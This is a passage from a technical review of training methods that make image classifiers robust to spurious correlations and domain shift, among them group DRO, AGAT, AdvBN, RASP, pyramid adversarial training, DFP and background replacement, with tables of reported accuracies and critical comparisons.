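Because the final layer is linear, the worst perturbation in a two-class problem with score $\langle w,z\rangle+b$ lowers an example's margin by $\varepsilon_g\|w\|$. Smaller groups have a larger budget $\varepsilon_g$, so the method requires a larger margin for them. In Waterbirds, the budget for the 56 waterbirds on land is almost eight times that for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues had already proposed adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which has a similar purpose. Comparing the two methods would show how much the feature perturbation adds.

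To test shifts within groups, Jo and colleagues changed only the rarest group in each of three datasets. In Colored MNIST they rotated its digits by 90° at test time. In Waterbirds they trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds, and in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with them. Worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

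| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical sets, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical sets, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

On the original datasets, the feature perturbations raise accuracy by about a point at most. They help more when the rare group itself changes, most clearly on CelebA, although even there accuracy remains 18 points below its original level. The shifted Waterbirds scores exceed the original ones because the original data contain three mislabelled species. Jo and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their method needs group labels for those data too.

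### Attributes and learned transformations

Group DRO can only recombine what the training set contains. To reach new values of an attribute, such as an unfamiliar position or viewing angle, a method has to create images. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, describe an image by a list of attributes $\alpha$ and search for harmful changes to that list:

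$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{|\hat\alpha_i-\alpha_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\,x_{\hat\alpha_i},\,y_i\big)$$

A small change in $\alpha$ can change the pixels greatly. For instance, shifting a digit by ten pixels alters most of its strokes. The search needs a differentiable function that redraws the image for any $\alpha$. Gokhale and colleagues use an exact geometric formula for rotation, shift and scale, and a mixture of blur and noise for image corruptions. For an object's size, shape, material and position, they train an image generator, AttGAN, on the training images.

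Their algorithm, AGAT, does not solve the problem as written. It looks for attributes $\hat\alpha$ that minimise

$$\ell_{\text{cls}} - \beta\big(\lambda_1\|z-\hat z\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\alpha-\hat\alpha\|^2\big)$$

where $z$ and $\hat z$ are the network's features for the original and the new image, and $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss. The search thus keeps the loss low while moving the features and attributes as far away as it can. It looks for unfamiliar images that the network still classifies correctly, instead of the most harmful ones. Every few epochs AGAT adds a batch of these images to the training set, by default 30% as many as there are originals. If $\beta$ is too high, the generator starts to draw several blocks of different colours in one picture, although colour is the label.

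The table compares AGAT with ordinary training and with ADA (accuracy in per cent):

| Test images | ERM | ADA | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured blocks, new size and position | 89.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| Coloured blocks, new material and position | 59.9 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Digits rotated by up to 45° | 84.4 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Digits shifted by up to 10 pixels | 27.7 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Digits rotated, shifted and scaled | 21.9 | 23.1 | 41.4 |
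| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 66.4 | 58.3 | 72.3 |

AGAT's large gains are on shifted digits, where the pixel distance is large and the transformation is known exactly. It hardly helps with rotation. In the harder block test, all the training blocks are in the northern half of the scene and all the test blocks are in the southern half, so the generator wasn't trained on southern blocks either.

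Random rotations, shifts and scalings of the training digits would be the natural control, since they use the same prior knowledge without any search. The closest baseline samples from a learned set of such transformations and scores 39.4% on the combined test, two points below AGAT. Most of the gain may therefore come from knowing the transformation. The tests also involve no spurious correlation with the label, because size in the blocks is correlated with position, not with colour.

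*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) learns the transformation from the training domains instead of requiring a description of it. It trains a generative model $G$ that redraws an image $x$ as it might look in domain $e$, then requires the classifier $f$ to make the same prediction for both versions, $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$. The training algorithm alternates between lowering the loss and raising the penalty for violating this constraint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the difficulties, including that the true $G$ is usually unknown. A generative model learned from photographs and cartoons has no information about sketches. The method's theory also assumes that the label probabilities for a given image stay fixed across domains, which rules out Colored MNIST.

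### Style statistics

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels, each of which maps where some pattern occurs. The mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of an image's style, such as its colours, contrast and texture. If a channel has the values 1 and 3 at two positions, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Raising the mean to 3 and halving the standard deviation gives 2.5 and 3.5, which changes the level and contrast but leaves the pattern stronger at the second position.

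Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, let an adversary set these statistics. Their method, AdvBN, replaces the features $f$ of a batch of images with

$$f' = \delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu) + \delta_\mu\,\mu,\qquad |\delta_\sigma-1|\le\varepsilon,\;\;|\delta_\mu-1|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ holds the channel means. PGD finds the pair of multipliers for each channel that raises the loss most. All images in a batch share the multipliers, which resembles DAT, but the perturbation starts afresh with every batch. Six steps of size 0.2 with $\varepsilon$ = 1.1 worked best, so a multiplier can range from −0.1 to 2.1. The adversary may therefore double a channel's contrast or remove it completely. The network then trains on both the clean and the perturbed features.

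Shu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in this way for 20 epochs on ImageNet. The first column gives a weighted error, where lower is better, and the others give accuracy in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet-C (error) | Instagram filters | Sketches | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 67.2 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Pixel perturbations | 73.7 | 68.2 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5 | 27.9 | 11.9 |

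AdvBN helps on all four and beats pixel perturbations on each. It also reduced errors when added to most of the data augmentation methods tested, which suggests it covers some changes they don't. However, the table has no error bars.

Kim and Han (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization*, perturb the statistics of each image separately. Their method, RASP, picks a wrong class at random and moves the image's style towards it for up to five steps, stopping once the probability of the true class falls below 0.8. It sometimes blends in features from an unperturbed pass to protect what the network has learned from the original images. On DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images of 345 classes in six styles, RASP raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 38.3% to 42.6%, with models selected on the training domains. Accuracy on sketches rose from 38.8%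 to 48.5%, but accuracy on photographs fell from 57.9% to 56.8%. With a ResNet-50, the average rose from 44.0% to 47.2%, compared with 46.5% for SWAD, a method that averages the weights of many training steps. These gains are larger than most in this field, and the domains again differ in style.

Style perturbations could also weaken a link between backgrounds and labels. If a network recognises camels by a channel that responds to sand, shifting a cow picture's style towards "camel" would increase that channel's activation while the label stays "cow". But the same shift would also increase the activation of a channel that responds to humps, which could weaken a useful link. Tests on pictures with swapped backgrounds could show which effect is larger, but tests on sketches and filtered pictures cannot.

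*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) studies style perturbations for microscope images of cells, whose appearance varies by laboratory batch. It argues that an earlier method of this kind, AdvStyle, can make the learned representation collapse because its adversary uses only the classification loss. RASP's stopping rule is one way to limit that risk.

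### Perturbations at several scales

Brightening a whole picture can move it a long way without hiding the object, whereas free changes to single pixels of the same total size can destroy it. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, therefore allow large changes only if they are coarse:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_s m_s\,C_\varepsilon(\delta_s)\Big)$$

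At scale $s$, all pixels in an $s\times s$ tile share one value of $\delta_s$ per colour channel. $C_\varepsilon$ limits each value to $\varepsilon = 6/255$, and the multiplier $m_s$ is 20 for $s = 32$, 10 for $s = 16$ and 1 for $s = 1$. The adversary moves the image towards a random wrong label, and the network trains on clean and perturbed images together. The method needs no domain labels or descriptions of the shift.

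A large tile can change by 20 × 6/255 ≈ 0.47. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is more than the 0.3 assumed for turning grass into sand, so the adversary could recolour a green field beige tile by tile. It could not reproduce the texture of sand, and it could also recolour the cow.

Herrmann and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

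| Perturbation in training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 29.3 | 17.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Random, several scales | 80.1 | 29.4 | 19.2 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.4 | 30.1 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial, several scales | 81.7 | 32.9 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 36.8 |

Pixel perturbations alone account for about 70% or more of the gain on sketches and other renditions. The coarse scales matter most on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where pixel perturbations add less than two points. Random perturbations with the same structure help little, so choosing them adversarially is worth the extra computation here.

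The ObjectNet result conflicts with earlier evidence from Moayeri and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained models had lower accuracy on ObjectNet as a share of their accuracy on ImageNet. Here the share rises from 0.37 to 0.40, and it does not fall even with pixel perturbations. Training on clean images alongside the perturbed ones may explain the difference, but the architecture and the attack also differ.

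In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) shared one multi-scale perturbation across the whole dataset, which cut training time from 89 hours to 27 and let them separate the effects of structure, sharing and clean images. In a smaller transformer, the shared perturbation raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.8% to 80.3%. Without the coarse scales, accuracy fell slightly below the baseline at every budget reported. Without the clean images, it dropped to 78.1%. DAT uses neither coarse scales nor clean images, so its perturbations might work better with both.

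Under domain shift, a shared perturbation improved accuracy less than separate ones did. On ImageNet-R, the shared perturbation gained 1.8 points at a budget of 8/255 and 3.4 points at 12/255, while separate perturbations found in five steps gained 5.0 points. On sketches, the shared perturbation gained 1.8 and 2.3 points at the same two budgets, and separate perturbations gained 2.7. The shared version takes much less computation, but these results provide no evidence that a common perturbation targets what changes between domains. Chiang and colleagues had no separate validation set for choosing the budget, though a second ImageNet test set gave a similar gain at 8/255.

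### Features that identify the domain

A network can also learn from domain labels which of its own features to disturb. Wang, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Domain Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization*, add a second output to the network that predicts which training domain an image comes from. Their method, DFP, computes the gradient of this domain loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ with respect to each internal feature $z_i$, then adds random noise with standard deviation

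$$\sigma_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{|\partial\mathcal{L}_d/\partial z_i|}{\|\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_d\|}$$

Features that reveal the domain get the most noise, which should make the main classifier rely on them less. The method does not search for a worst case, so each batch needs only two forward and two backward passes.

With a ResNet-18, DFP scored 83.0% on PACS, 64.0% on OfficeHome and 44.2% on Terra Incognita, compared with 80.1%, 62.6% and 42.3% for ERM. Adding noise of equal strength to every feature gave 81.3% on PACS, so it accounts for 1.2 of the 2.9 points gained there. In another experiment comparing two places to add the noise, DFP scored 82.2% on PACS with both, which would reduce its lead over equal-strength noise from 1.7 points to 0.9. Group DRO does not help on these datasets, since no mixture of the training domains contains the new one. In Ye and colleagues' runs, it scored below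 ERM on all three, with 80.4%, 63.2% and 36.8%.

DFP looks for features whose values differ between domains, so it suits diversity shift. In Colored MNIST, both colours are equally common in every domain, so the domain can't be predicted from colour alone. The domains differ only in how often colour matches the digit's shape, which is 65% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The best possible domain classifier would be right 52.5% of the time, and it would use shape as much as colour. Nothing would therefore lead DFP to put more noise on colour, the spurious feature, than on shape.

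Wang, Zhang and Zhou also tested DFP on social networks from American universities. The task was to label people in the network of a university that supplied no training data. With three different sets of training networks, DFP changed average accuracy over three test networks by −0.2, +1.3 and +3.7 points. Most of the 3.7-point gain came from one test network, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.3%, with errors of more than five points on each score.

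### Replacing backgrounds without an adversary

Image generators can now produce the backgrounds that a masked adversary would have to search for. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use pretrained models to locate the object in each training picture and a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They train the network to give versions of the same object similar features, then fine-tune it with group DRO, whose weighting of the groups is the only adversarial part of the method.

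On Waterbirds, three papers report worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Paper | ERM | Group DRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0 | 86.0 | – |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6 | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 0.2 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8 | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 92.5 ± 0.3 |

Neither new method clearly beats group DRO here, as expected if reweighting already handles the shift. The generated backgrounds help more on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context, where worst-group accuracy rose from 67.1% with group DRO to 81.7%. On NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, it rose from 76.1% to 87.4%, but DFR, which only retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, reached 87.3%.

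New backgrounds alone did not improve accuracy. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the feature-alignment step and trained on the generated pictures with group DRO, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than with plain group DRO. Training on only the most harmful of the four backgrounds for each picture, instead of all four, would show whether choosing backgrounds adversarially helps.

In *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026), a frozen network divides each picture into seven regions and represents each region as a list of numbers. A vision-language model ranks the regions by relevance to the researchers' text description of the task. Training keeps the top region, replaces the other six with regions of the same rank from a random picture, and leaves the label unchanged. The method requires neither group labels nor an image generator.

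Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++, ranking the regions raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 55.5%, and replacing them raised it to 65.3%. Adding IRM, with domain labels predicted by a vision-language model, brought it to 72.7%. The method therefore complements objectives that seek invariance. These scores come from a small classifier on frozen features, so they are not comparable with those of fully trained networks.

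On CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature for hair colour, replacement reached only 60.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84.1% for DFR on the same features. Hair and face probably often fall in the same or neighbouring regions, so replacing whole regions cannot easily separate them.
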